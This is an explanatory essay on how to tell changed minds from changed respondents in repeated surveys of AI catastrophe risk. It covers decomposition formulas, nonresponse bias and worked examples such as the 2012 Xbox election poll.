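# Telling changed minds from changed respondents in repeated surveys of AI risk

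## What a shift between two survey waves can mean

Researchers and pollsters regularly ask AI specialists, forecasters and members of the public how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, or how much the prospect worries them. The probability or level of concern a person reports is their stated risk. Some of these surveys are repeated every year or so, and each round is called a wave. The average stated risk can differ between two waves because people changed their minds, because the waves reached different people, or because the question was put differently. The averages alone don't show which of these happened. Readers tend to assume that people changed their minds, and conclude, for example, that AI researchers or Americans have become more or less worried since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

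Press reports often imply a change without giving the figures to support one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took a new survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". Yet Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had already concluded from surveys in 2022 and 2023 that concern about existential risk was common among AI researchers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and wrote that loss of human control over AI "has been emerging as a more pressing concern". The 64% figure can't show a trend without a figure from an earlier wave to compare it with.

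Even with two waves of a survey, people can overstate what the data show. VentureBeat described researchers as "increasingly concerned" when it reported on the 2023 survey, although the mean probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes had fallen since 2022. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that ran both waves, announced that the expected time to human-level AI had dropped by one to five decades. The group compared answers to matching questions, but the earlier answers came from 738 researchers and the later ones from a new sample of 2,778.

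### Four sources of a shift

Suppose a town council surveys residents about a proposed wind farm two years in a row, and support rises from 40% to 50%. Any of four things could explain the rise, alone or together.

Individual updating happens when the same person's beliefs change between waves. For example, a shopkeeper who opposed the wind farm last year has since visited one and now supports it.

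Population turnover is a change in who belongs to the group. If some retired opponents of an idea move out of a town and young families who like it move in, the town's opinion really has changed, even though no individual has changed their mind. The same can happen in a research field that takes in many newcomers between waves.

A composition shift is a change in who answers. Turnover usually causes one, because newcomers also get the form, but the sample can change even when the town's population doesn't. If opponents decide they have lost and don't return the form, measured support rises even though support in the town hasn't changed.

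The last possibility is that the measurement changed, for example if last year's question was about "a wind farm" and this year's is about "a wind farm that will lower your bills".

Which of these matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A minister who wants to know what AI researchers think now can treat turnover and updating alike, since both change what the field thinks. Someone who wants to know whether several years of rapid AI progress persuaded doubters needs evidence of updating in particular. The sentence "AI researchers are more worried than they were in 2022" easily misleads because it can describe either turnover or updating.

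A single event can also shift survey results in several of these ways. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Publicity on that scale may well change minds about extinction risk, and it may also change who opens an invitation to a survey about AI.

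One comparison combines nearly all the possible causes of a shift. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered the original version of the question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Likely reasons the paper lists for the gap include a self-selected audience, a different population, an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", answers in preset ranges instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Only the last of these could have led people to change their minds. The two groups are so plainly different that the tenfold gap in medians is unlikely to be mistaken for a rise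 in worry. Between two waves of one survey, the same causes can be present to a lesser degree and are much harder to spot.

### What each survey design can observe

A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a newly drawn sample in each wave. For each wave of the AI Impacts surveys, for example, the team writes to researchers who have recently published in leading AI venues. This design can detect a change in the group's average but not in any one person.

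A panel puts the same questions to the same people in more than one wave, so researchers can directly observe whether those who stay in it change their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor generalist forecasters materially moved the other side's views during four months of discussion in 2022. That finding depended on following the same participants throughout rather than surveying two separate samples.

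On an open forecasting platform, people can join, revise their forecasts and leave whenever they like. Metaculus, a public site, is the best-known example. Its community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so it reflects the current opinion of whoever has been forecasting. Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus median date for advanced AI that moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. This shift could mean that long-standing users brought their dates forward by eight years, that newcomers with earlier dates joined, or that older forecasts lost weight.

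### Net change, gross change and the choice of average

Even when the same people answer both waves, the change in an aggregate figure doesn't show how many of them changed their answers. Suppose 40 out of 100 people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more in the first wave, and 45 do so in the second. The share rises by 5 percentage points, which is the net change. The gross change is the number of people who crossed the 10% line in either direction, and it could be anywhere from 5 to 85. It is 5 if five people moved up and none moved down, and 45 if 25 moved up and 20 moved down. It is 85 if all 40 people who started at 10% or more dropped below the line and 45 of the other 60 moved up.

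The limits are easy to work out for any pair of waves. If the group's membership stays fixed, and the share above the line is *p*₁ in the first wave and *p*₂ in the second, then the proportion of people who crossed it lies between

|*p*₂ − *p*₁| and the smaller of *p*₁ + *p*₂ and 2 − *p*₁ − *p*₂.

A repeated cross-section gives only the share of people above the line in each wave. Those two shares limit the proportion who crossed it to a range, which is usually too wide to be useful. A flat trend is not evidence of settled opinion. If 40% are above the line in both waves, anywhere from none to 80% of the group may have crossed it. A panel shows how many people crossed, but that number will tend to overstate real revisions, since a person with no firm figure in mind may write 5% one year and 10% the next without having thought about AI in between.

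Whether a survey shows a shift can also depend on whether you compare means or medians. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a few very high answers pull it up. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted. If five people give risks of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the mean is 15.6% and the median is 5%. If the most worried person lowers their answer to 20%, the mean falls to 7.6% and the median stays at 5%. The same thing happens if that person still believes 60% but skips the second wave, and someone who believes 20% answers instead.

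Between the 2022 and 2023 waves of the AI Impacts survey, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Rounding partly explains why the median didn't move. People answer in round numbers, so a large block of respondents answers exactly 5%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 45th percentile of the answers on extinction is also 5%. Many respondents can change their answers without moving a median that falls in the middle of such a block, but if it falls near the edge, a few can move it from 5% to 10%.

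A third way to summarise some polls is to give the most common answer. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes an earlier poll of its own in which the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. A newspaper that printed the most common answer one year and the median the next could report a fifteenfold rise even if no respondent had changed their answer.

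### Whether the measurement stayed the same

A change in measurement is the easiest of the four sources to look for, because it leaves traces in published documents. A reader can compare the two waves' question wording, answer format, question order, survey mode (online, by telephone, face to face) and method of combining answers. If any of these differ, the results could differ even for a person whose belief hasn't changed. This is also true of a panel, which surveys the same people in each wave.

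Two American polls on whether AI will destroy humanity cannot show a trend in either direction, because they used different answer scales. In October 2025, the polling firm YouGov found that 53% of adults thought this outcome somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, the firm Public First, polling for *Politico*, found that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). If the moderate answers are counted, the share of worried Americans rose from 53% to 63% in eleven months, but if they are left out, it fell to 37%. The polls give no way to tell whether a "moderate" risk corresponds to "somewhat likely".

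A difference in answer format can be harder to notice than a difference in wording, and can matter more. The AI Impacts surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they use two formats. Half the respondents name the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that it will have happened by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both sets of answers are points on a curve of cumulative probability over time, and a perfectly consistent person would produce the same curve either way. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 wave, records an effect of the format on every forecasting question. In 2023, the researchers who named years gave a 50% date 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years.

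The team had assigned the formats at random, so the two halves differed only by chance in who they were and what they believed. The 17-year gap is the work of the format. It is also larger than the shift that made news that year, when the combined 50% date moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. Had the share of respondents in each format changed between the waves, the combined date could have moved with no help from anyone's beliefs. A rough calculation gives the scale: with equal halves, the simple average of 17 and 34 is 25.5 years, and with four-fifths of respondents on the slower format it would be 30.6. (The published method averages whole probability curves, so the true figures would differ somewhat.)

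The shift to earlier dates remained statistically significant when Grace and colleagues repeated the comparison using only respondents who named years. In 2023, even the question format that produced later dates gave 34 years, below the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

Question order and preamble may matter as much. The same surveys also ask when all *occupations* will be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event as machines outperforming people at every task. The 2023 answer was 2116, about 70 years later than the answer about tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that the occupations question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and that only the tasks question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Comparing the tasks date from one wave with the occupations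 date from another would show a shift of decades even if no respondent had changed their mind.

Estimates of very small probabilities are the most sensitive to how a question is asked. Alongside the 2022 forecasting tournament, the organisers surveyed college graduates with no special expertise. Some questions asked for a percentage. For others, respondents first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the two methods gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly one million. For human extinction by 2100, the median was 5% with the percentage format and 1 in 15 million with the other method. Because the examples and the answer format changed together, the result does not show which caused the difference, and either could have.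 Percentages encourage answers in whole numbers between 1 and 99. The "1 in X" form can also mislead, and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

People disagree about whether specialists' answers would shift as much. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it was smaller among the tournament's experts, most of whom already held considered views. Another commenter replied that an effect of three or four orders of magnitude would still transform the experts' estimates. AI Impacts doubts that its own 5% median comes from respondents who believe the risk is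 minute. It argues that a researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that respondents who have thought a great deal about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Both are fair arguments about the level of stated risk, but neither is a test. The answer matters less for comparing waves, because a distortion that works the same way both times will usually leave the direction of a shift intact. However, switching from one format to the other between waves would hide any change of mind that a survey could hope to find.

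The AI Impacts surveys do well on this check. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, apart from some new questions and a few small edits to descriptions that had become inaccurate. Those edits point to a limit of the check, since the wording of a question can stay the same while the thing it refers to changes. "Future AI advances" may well have brought different machines to mind in 2016 than a year after ChatGPT.

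When a question has to change, researchers can measure the effect of the change by giving the old and new versions to random halves of the same wave. AI Impacts did this in 2023 with its question on how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half the respondents saw the four examples of such research used in earlier waves, and half saw those four plus one about bias. The answers did not differ, so the team pooled them and kept its comparison with earlier years. Without either a constant question or a test like this, a claim that individuals revised their views is unsupported.

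The average date researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. The questions were nearly identical, which rules out a large change in measurement as the reason. Researchers may have changed their minds, but we can't tell from the published averages whether those who answered in 2022 would have named an earlier date a year later, because the averages don't track the same people across waves.

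## Splitting a shift into changed minds and changed respondents

A survey team that knows who answered both waves can work out how much of a shift in the average came from those people and how much came from others joining or dropping out. Stayers answered both waves, leavers only the first, and entrants only the second. A leaver may have quit AI research or just ignored the second invitation, so population turnover and other composition shifts both show up as leavers and entrants.

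### Stayers, leavers and entrants

Call the stayers' mean stated risk *S*₁ in the first wave and *S*₂ in the second. Call the leavers' mean *L* and the entrants' mean *E*. Stayers make up a proportion *s*₁ of the first wave's respondents and *s*₂ of the second's. (The two proportions can differ, since 300 stayers are 60% of a wave of 500 but 30% of a wave of 1,000.) The overall means, *M*₁ and *M*₂, are then

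*M*₁ = *s*₁*S*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)*L* = *S*₁ + (1 − *s*₁)(*L* − *S*₁)

*M*₂ = *s*₂*S*₂ + (1 − *s*₂)*E* = *S*₂ + (1 − *s*₂)(*E* − *S*₂).

The right-hand versions start from the stayers' mean and add the amount by which everyone else pulls the average away from it. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the total change:

*M*₂ − *M*₁ = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + (1 − *s*₂)(*E* − *S*₂) − (1 − *s*₁)(*L* − *S*₁).

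The first term is the average change in answers among stayers, the people who answered twice. It is the only part of the formula that compares the same people at two dates, and it equals the shift the survey would have shown if only stayers had responded.

The second term is how much entrants move the second wave's mean away from the stayers' mean. It is zero if entrants are as worried as stayers, however many entrants there are. The third term is how much leavers moved the first wave's mean away from the stayers' mean. It is subtracted because that effect disappears when they leave. If leavers were more worried than stayers, their departure lowers the mean.

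The formula is an identity, so it holds for any set of answers without statistical assumptions. Melitz and Polanec (2015) derived the same identity in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* to study the productivity of an industry where some firms survive, some close and some open.

Two invented surveys show what the formula can reveal. In both, stayers make up 60% of each wave.

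| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers' mean, wave 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Stayers' mean, wave 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Leavers' mean | 25% | 25% |
| Entrants' mean | 5% | 17.5% |
| Overall mean, wave 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Overall mean, wave 2 | 8% | 16% |
| Stayers' term | 0 | +5 points |
| Entrants' term | −2 points | +1 point |
| Leavers' term | −6 points | −6 points |

Suppose nobody in the first survey has changed their mind. The mean still halves, from 16% to 8%. Most of the fall comes from losing the worried leavers, and the rest from entrants who are calmer than the stayers. A headline saying that worry about AI had collapsed would be wrong about every individual in the survey.

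The stayers raise their estimates from 10% to 15% in the second survey, but the overall mean stays at 16%, so the two averages alone hide the change. Losing the worried leavers lowers the mean by six points, the stayers' increase adds five, and the entrants add one. The entrants' term is positive even though they are less worried than the leavers, because the formula compares them with the stayers in the second survey.

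That choice of comparison affects the result. Melitz and Polanec compare their formula with two older ones, which measure all three groups against a single benchmark, such as the overall average in the first period. All three formulas add up to the same total but divide it differently. Labour productivity in Slovenian manufacturing rose by about 50% between 1995 and 2000. On Melitz and Polanec's formula, new firms lowered the total by 2 percentage points, because they were less productive than surviving firms in 2000. The older formulas put the new firms' contribution at +4 and +10 points. Because productivity was rising, new firms could be less productive than surviving firms in 2000 and still exceed a benchmark that included earlier data.

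The same thing would happen in a survey of AI risk if worry rose among everyone. Entrants would look worried compared with the first wave, and an older formula would attribute part of the general change of mind to their arrival. In the second invented survey, either older formula attributes only three points to the stayers instead of five. An analyst who reports that "updating explains" some part of a shift therefore needs to say which formula they used.

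The stayers' term is also limited because it describes only the people who answered twice. Nobody knows what the leavers would have said in the second wave, or what the entrants would have said in the first. Melitz and Polanec face the same gap with firms. The data from the first survey could not confirm the supposition that no minds changed, since the leavers might have become as calm as the stayers after their only interview. The term is also a net change, so opposite moves among the stayers cancel out.

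The identity can't separate changed minds from changed respondents when the two waves have no respondents in common. With no stayers, it reduces to *E* − *L*, which equals the original shift. A survey that draws a new sample from a large field each time is close to this case, even if a few people answer twice.

### When individuals cannot be linked

Without links between individuals, the usual fallback is to compare groups. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their make-up (one might have more old people) and a part due to differences between people of the same kind. The same arithmetic works for two waves of a survey. Let *w* be a group's share of the respondents and *m* its mean stated risk, with 1 and 2 marking the waves. Then

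*M*₂ − *M*₁ = Σ ½(*m*₁ + *m*₂)(*w*₂ − *w*₁) + Σ ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂)(*m*₂ − *m*₁),

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The first sum is the effect of groups growing or shrinking, and the second is the effect of change within them. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out, the calculation needs only each group's share and rate. Anyone can do it from a published table without seeing individual answers.

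Suppose a survey of AI researchers has two groups, and the waves come out like this:

| | Share, wave 1 | Mean risk, wave 1 | Share, wave 2 | Mean risk, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 70% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| Company researchers | 30% | 20% | 50% | 18% |
| All respondents | 100% | 11.6% | 100% | 14% |

The mean rose by 2.4 points, and five-sixths of that rise came from the change in the mix of respondents. University researchers' answers average 9% over the two waves, and their share of respondents fell by 20 points. Company researchers' answers average 19%, and their share rose by 20 points, so the change in mix adds 0.2 × (19 − 9) = 2 points. University researchers' average answer also rose by two points, while company researchers' fell by two. Weighted by the groups' average shares of 60% and 40%, these changes add 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 points.

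The answer depends partly on the weights. Change within the groups comes to 0.8 points if the analyst uses the first wave's make-up for both waves, and zero if the analyst uses the second wave's. Kitagawa's averaged version gives 0.4, halfway between the two. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports the discrepancy as a separate interaction term. In that version, make-up adds 2.4 points, change within groups adds 0.8, and the interaction subtracts 0.8. When the weights matter this much, it is more informative to report that university researchers moved up two points and company researchers moved down two than to argue over the right total.

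Change within a group counts as updating only if the group's members in the second wave are the same sort of people as its members in the first. In the first invented survey in the previous section, nobody changed their mind. But if the leavers, stayers and entrants were all university researchers of similar age, Kitagawa's method would attribute the whole eight-point fall to change within the group.

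Fixed characteristics, such as year of birth or of first publication, make better groups than ones that can change, such as employer. If the share of company researchers rises, the same people may have changed jobs, with no one joining or leaving the survey. A characteristic must also become more or less common between waves to explain a shift. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual that extends Kitagawa's method to any number of factors and populations, uses poverty as its example. A person's race may help predict whether they are poor, but a change in the country's racial make-up may explain little of a change in the poverty rate. Similarly, working on AI safety could be the best predictor of a researcher's stated risk and still explain none of a shift, if safety researchers are 10% of both waves.

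### Reweighting to a fixed make-up

Reweighting gives the same kind of answer by changing how much each respondent counts. In the example, an analyst can match the second wave's make-up to the first's by counting each university researcher 1.4 times (70 ÷ 50) and each company researcher 0.6 times (30 ÷ 50). The second wave's mean then falls from 14% to 12.4%, which leaves 0.8 points of the rise. When the analyst adjusts for many characteristics at once, separate groups become too small to use. The analyst can then estimate how likely a person with given characteristics is to belong to each wave and compute the weights from those probabilities.

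What a weighted trend measures depends on the population make-up each wave is weighted to match. Pollsters usually weight each wave to the population at the time, which corrects for an unrepresentative sample but leaves the effect of population turnover in the trend. Weighting every wave to the same fixed make-up removes the effects of both unrepresentative samples and turnover, as far as the recorded characteristics capture them.

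Suppose the first wave in the example matched the field, and that company researchers then grew from 30% to 40% of the field, though they were 50% of the second sample. Weighted to the field as it now stands, the second wave's mean is 13.2%. The rise of 2.4 points then splits evenly:

- 0.8 points because the second sample had too many company researchers (14% against 13.2%)
- 0.8 points because the field itself changed (13.2% against 12.4%)
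- 0.8 points from change within the groups (12.4% against 11.6%)

The rise from 11.6% to 13.2% measures the change in the field's opinion, but only the last 0.8 points are evidence about whether researchers were persuaded.

*Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) sets out the assumption that reweighting relies on, which is called ignorability. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, anything unrecorded that affects their answers must have the same distribution in both waves. A survey that attracts unusually worried university researchers to the same degree each time will get the level of worry wrong but can still get the change right. If worried people become keener to respond between waves, the assumption fails. Reweighting also fails if a kind of respondent disappears altogether, because there is no one left in that group to weight.

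Fortin and colleagues also warn that these methods divide a change into parts without explaining how it came about. In their example, the wages of non-union workers don't show what everyone would earn without trade unions, because abolishing unions would change non-union wages too. Newcomers to a research field may likewise persuade the people already there. The two parts of the split would still add up to the total change, but the part labelled as change within groups would not have happened without the newcomers.

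### Change within cohorts and cohort replacement

Analyses of long-running surveys most often group respondents by year of birth. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh adapted Kitagawa's formula so that each group is a birth cohort, the people born in the same span of years. The total change then splits into change within cohorts and cohort replacement, which is the effect of older cohorts dying out while younger ones reach adulthood and enter the survey.

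Firebaugh also devised a regression version that avoids sorting people into broad age bands. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) describe the steps in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*. The analyst pools all the waves and fits a linear equation that predicts a person's answer from the survey year and their birth year. Change within cohorts is the survey-year coefficient times the number of years between the first and last waves. Cohort replacement is the birth-year coefficient times the change in respondents' mean birth year.

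For AI researchers, the year of first publication could stand in for birth year. Suppose two waves are two years apart, and the equation shows stated risk rising by one point per survey year and by half a point for each later year of entry into the field. If the respondents' average year of entry moved from 2014 to 2018, change within cohorts contributes 1 × 2 = 2 points and replacement contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. The average year of entry can rise by more than the number of years between waves when many newcomers enter a field.

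Kranjac and Wagmiller applied the method to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that draws a new sample for each wave. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relationships rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Change within cohorts contributed about 27 points and cohort replacement about 17. The share hardly moved between 1973 and 1991, because cohort replacement added an estimated 4.8 points while change within cohorts subtracted 4.6.

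For that early period, the two parts sum to 0.2 points, while the reported rise was 3.5. The regression version approximates change with straight lines, which missed most of this small rise. The replacement estimate also depended on which other variables were in the equation. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for changes in education, religious attendance and other characteristics of the population, the replacement estimate for the whole period fell by 46%, while the estimate for change within cohorts barely changed.

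Replacement is slow in a national population. It contributed about 8 points to the shift between 2002 and 2018, or half a point a year, on a question that sharply divided the generations. Over the two or three years between most polls on AI, births and deaths probably can't move the public's average by more than a point or two. A young and growing research field could see more replacement in a single year than the public does in that time.

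The method can't fully separate the effects of age, date and generation, because a person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year. If junior researchers are always more worried than senior ones, only because people worry less as they gain experience, the method would still show worry falling within cohorts and a new, more worried generation replacing an old one.

A cohort's average can also shift without any individual changing their mind, because each wave reaches different members of the cohort and, in a research field, the membership itself changes. For example, if the most worried researchers who entered in 2015 have left for policy jobs by 2025, the mean level of worry among those still publishing will be lower even though nobody has reconsidered.

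Survey procedures can have a similar effect. Gummer (2019), in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change in Nonresponse Bias*, applied Firebaugh's method to how well German and American surveys represented each birth cohort. In the German survey, both switches to sampling from population registers improved representation, and nearly all of the improvement appeared as change within cohorts.

### How many people could have moved

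All the methods for unlinked waves estimate net change, within groups or overall. Two cross-sections give only the limits on gross change set out earlier, and these can be very wide.

Suppose nobody enters or leaves a population, and the share who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more falls from 50% to 40%. Anywhere from 10% to 90% of people may have crossed the 10% threshold, in either direction.

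Breaking the results down by group can narrow the range greatly. Suppose the population above has two equal halves with fixed membership. In one half, the share above the line fell from 90% to 70%, and in the other it was 10% both times. Between 20% and 40% of people in the first half must have crossed the line, and between 0 and 20% in the second. For the whole population, the range shrinks from 10–90% to 10–30%. Groups whose members nearly all agree are the most useful, because few of their members can have crossed in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

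When the population does turn over, replacing 15% of it can move the share holding a view by at most 15 points, and only if every leaver was on one side and every entrant on the other. Keskintürk et al. cite General Social Survey figures in which support for legalising marijuana rose from about 35% of American adults in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. If 15% of adults were new by then, replacement could account for at most 15 of the 25 points. Support among the remaining 85% must have risen by at least about 12 points, which means many individuals changed their minds. This calculation doesn't require linking each person's answers across surveys, but both samples must represent the population.

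Two cross-sections give much weaker evidence of changed minds when the shift is small, as shifts in surveys of AI risk usually are. The mean in the AI Impacts surveys fell by five points between 2022 and 2023. If the people who dropped out were on average 25 points more worried than those who replaced them, a turnover of 20% would produce the whole fall. The shift must be large compared with the turnover for two cross-sections to prove that people changed their minds.

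### Why medians need different treatment

The identity works because the mean of a whole sample is the weighted average of its groups' means. Medians, like other quantiles, don't have this property (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). For example, four stayers might answer 1%, 10%, 10% and 20% in both waves, while three leavers answer 1%, 5% and 5% in the first wave and three entrants answer 5%, 5% and 50% in the second. The stayers' median is 10% in both waves, and the leavers and entrants both have a median of 5%, but the median of the whole sample rises from 5% to 10%.

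The stayers' median is 10% both times, and the leavers' and entrants' medians are both 5%. Putting these medians into the formula in place of means gives a predicted change of zero, yet the overall median rises from 5% to 10%. The overall median depends on how many answers lie on each side of it, and the groups' medians don't give those counts.

The simplest remedy is to report the share of people above a threshold. A share is a mean in which everyone above the threshold counts as 1 and everyone else as 0, so the identity and Kitagawa's formula apply to it exactly. In the example, the share who answer 10% or more rises from three in seven to four in seven. The stayers' term is zero, so the whole rise comes from entrants replacing leavers.

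Several thresholds, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, give a fuller picture than one, and fixing them in advance stops an analyst from choosing the threshold that shows the biggest shift. The analyst should also specify whether answers exactly at a threshold count. So many people answer exactly 5% or 10% that "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" can give very different shares.

An analyst who wants to keep the median can reweight the second wave to match the first wave's make-up and recompute the median. The difference between the first wave's median and the reweighted one is change within groups, and the difference between the reweighted median and the second wave's actual median is the effect of the change in make-up. Fortin and colleagues consider this two-way split largely a solved problem for medians and other summaries of a distribution, provided that ignorability holds. Publishing the whole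 reweighted distribution is better still, because readers can then calculate any summary from it.

It is harder to split a change in the median further, to show how much each characteristic contributed. *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2018) extends the regression method to summaries other than the mean. For a median, the method replaces each person's answer with a number that approximates how much that person affects the median. The approximation depends on how densely answers are packed around the median, and it works best when they are spread smoothly, as wages roughly are. In the AI Impacts surveys, many people answered exactly 5%, which makes the approximation unreliable, so it is safer to use the share of answers above a threshold.

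## How selective response creates or hides a shift

Most people who receive a survey invitation ignore it, and those who reply may hold different views from those who don't. Survey researchers call the resulting error nonresponse bias. A constant bias distorts the level of stated risk more than the trend, but a bias that changes between waves can create a trend or cancel out a real one.

### The response-rate formula

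Call researchers concerned if they put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Suppose a survey team invites *N* researchers, of whom a share *p* are concerned. A proportion *r* of the unconcerned reply, and concerned researchers are *k* times as likely to reply. The team therefore receives *Npkr* answers from concerned researchers and *N*(1 − *p*)*r* from the others. Dividing the first number by the total gives the share who appear to be concerned, *q*:

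*q* = *kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

*N* and *r* cancel out, so only *k*, the ratio between the two response rates, matters. A survey with a 5% response rate is accurate if *k* is 1, while one with a 60% response rate can overstate concern by 20 points. For example, if 40% of researchers are concerned, and 90% of them reply but only 40% of the other researchers do, then 60% of respondents will be concerned.

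The table shows three ways in which two waves can go.

| | True share concerned | *k* | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 40% → 50% | 1.5 → 1.5 | 50% → 60% |
| False fall | 40% → 40% | 1.5 → 1 | 50% → 40% |
| Hidden rise | 40% → 50% | 1.5 → 1 | 50% → 50% |

In the false fall, measured concern drops by ten points although nobody has changed their mind. If concerned researchers put the risk at 30% on average and the others put it at 2%, the survey's mean also falls, from 16% to 13.2%.

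This can happen even when the overall response rate stays the same. Suppose 12% of concerned researchers and 8% of the others reply to the first wave, and 9.6% of each group reply to the second. The overall response rate is 9.6% both times, but *k* falls from 1.5 to 1.

A constant bias never reverses the direction of a trend, but it can stretch or shrink it. With *k* fixed at 3, a true rise from 10% to 20% looks like a rise from 25% to 43%, while a true rise from 80% to 90% looks like one from 92% to 96%. The distortion is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of concerned to unconcerned people:

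*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) = *k* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Selective response multiplies the odds by *k*, so if *k* is the same in both waves, it cancels when an analyst divides one wave's odds by the other's. But a small change in *k* can produce a typical shift. The observed share would rise from 40% to 45% without anyone changing their mind if *k* rose by about 23%, for example if the response rate of concerned people went from 10% to 12.3% while everyone else's stayed at 10%.

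An analyst who guesses *k* can also estimate the true share from the observed one, since *p* = *q* ÷ (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)). In the AI Impacts survey, about 40% of respondents gave extinction or similarly bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. One commenter discussing the survey calculated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be about 20% (18% by the formula). The commenter thought this a significant revision, but comparable to other sources of error in the survey. That is reasonable for an estimate of the level of concern at one time, but in a trend, an error of 20 points in one wave and none in the next would be far larger than the shifts people usually report.

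### The swing voters of 2012

The best-documented case of a false trend comes from the 2012 American presidential election. In mid-September, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in the polling average. Obama performed poorly by most accounts in their debate on 3 October, and Romney led in nine of the twelve polls taken over the following week. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that most of the swing came from a change in who answered the polls, although commentators had concluded that Romney had taken voters from Obama.

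The polling organisation Pew had Obama ahead of Romney by 51% to 42% in September and level with him at 46% just after the debate. Between the two polls, the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for the Republican, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, or the October sample contained more Republicans. The data couldn't show which, because Pew had interviewed different people each time.

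If respondents remembered their 2008 votes accurately, their answers give a rough measure of how much *k* changed. Pew's September sample had 1.47 Obama voters for every McCain voter, and its October sample had 1.14. Obama's 2008 voters had therefore become about 23% less likely to take part, relative to McCain's.

To find out whether individuals had changed their votes, Gelman and colleagues interviewed the same people repeatedly, using a daily poll on the Xbox gaming platform for the last 45 days of the campaign. Users had to find the poll themselves and could answer it every day. On their first visit they gave their age, sex, race, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The analysis covers 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate, with an average of about four interviews each. The sample did not resemble the electorate, since 93% were men and two-thirds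 were under 30, but it was large enough for the researchers to correct for that.

The researchers first divided voters into 6,528 types by sex, race, age, education and state. They estimated Obama's support within each type, using a model that draws on similar types where respondents are few, and then weighted the types to match the 2008 electorate. With this adjustment, the Xbox poll showed Obama's support falling six points in the four days after the debate, much the same drop as in the ordinary polls.

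They then repeated the calculation, adding party, ideology and 2008 vote. The fall shrank to between two and three points, and Obama kept the lead throughout. For about two weeks after the debate, Democrats had been much less likely than Republicans to answer, even among people of the same age, sex, race, education and state. By the third debate they were answering as often as before.

Part of the swing was real, and it came mainly from independents, moderates and people who hadn't voted in 2008. The researchers estimated individual switching directly among 12,425 people who answered in both the week before the debate and the week after, again weighting to the electorate. About 3% changed their answer, most often from Obama to undecided or a third party. Only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% from Romney to Obama.

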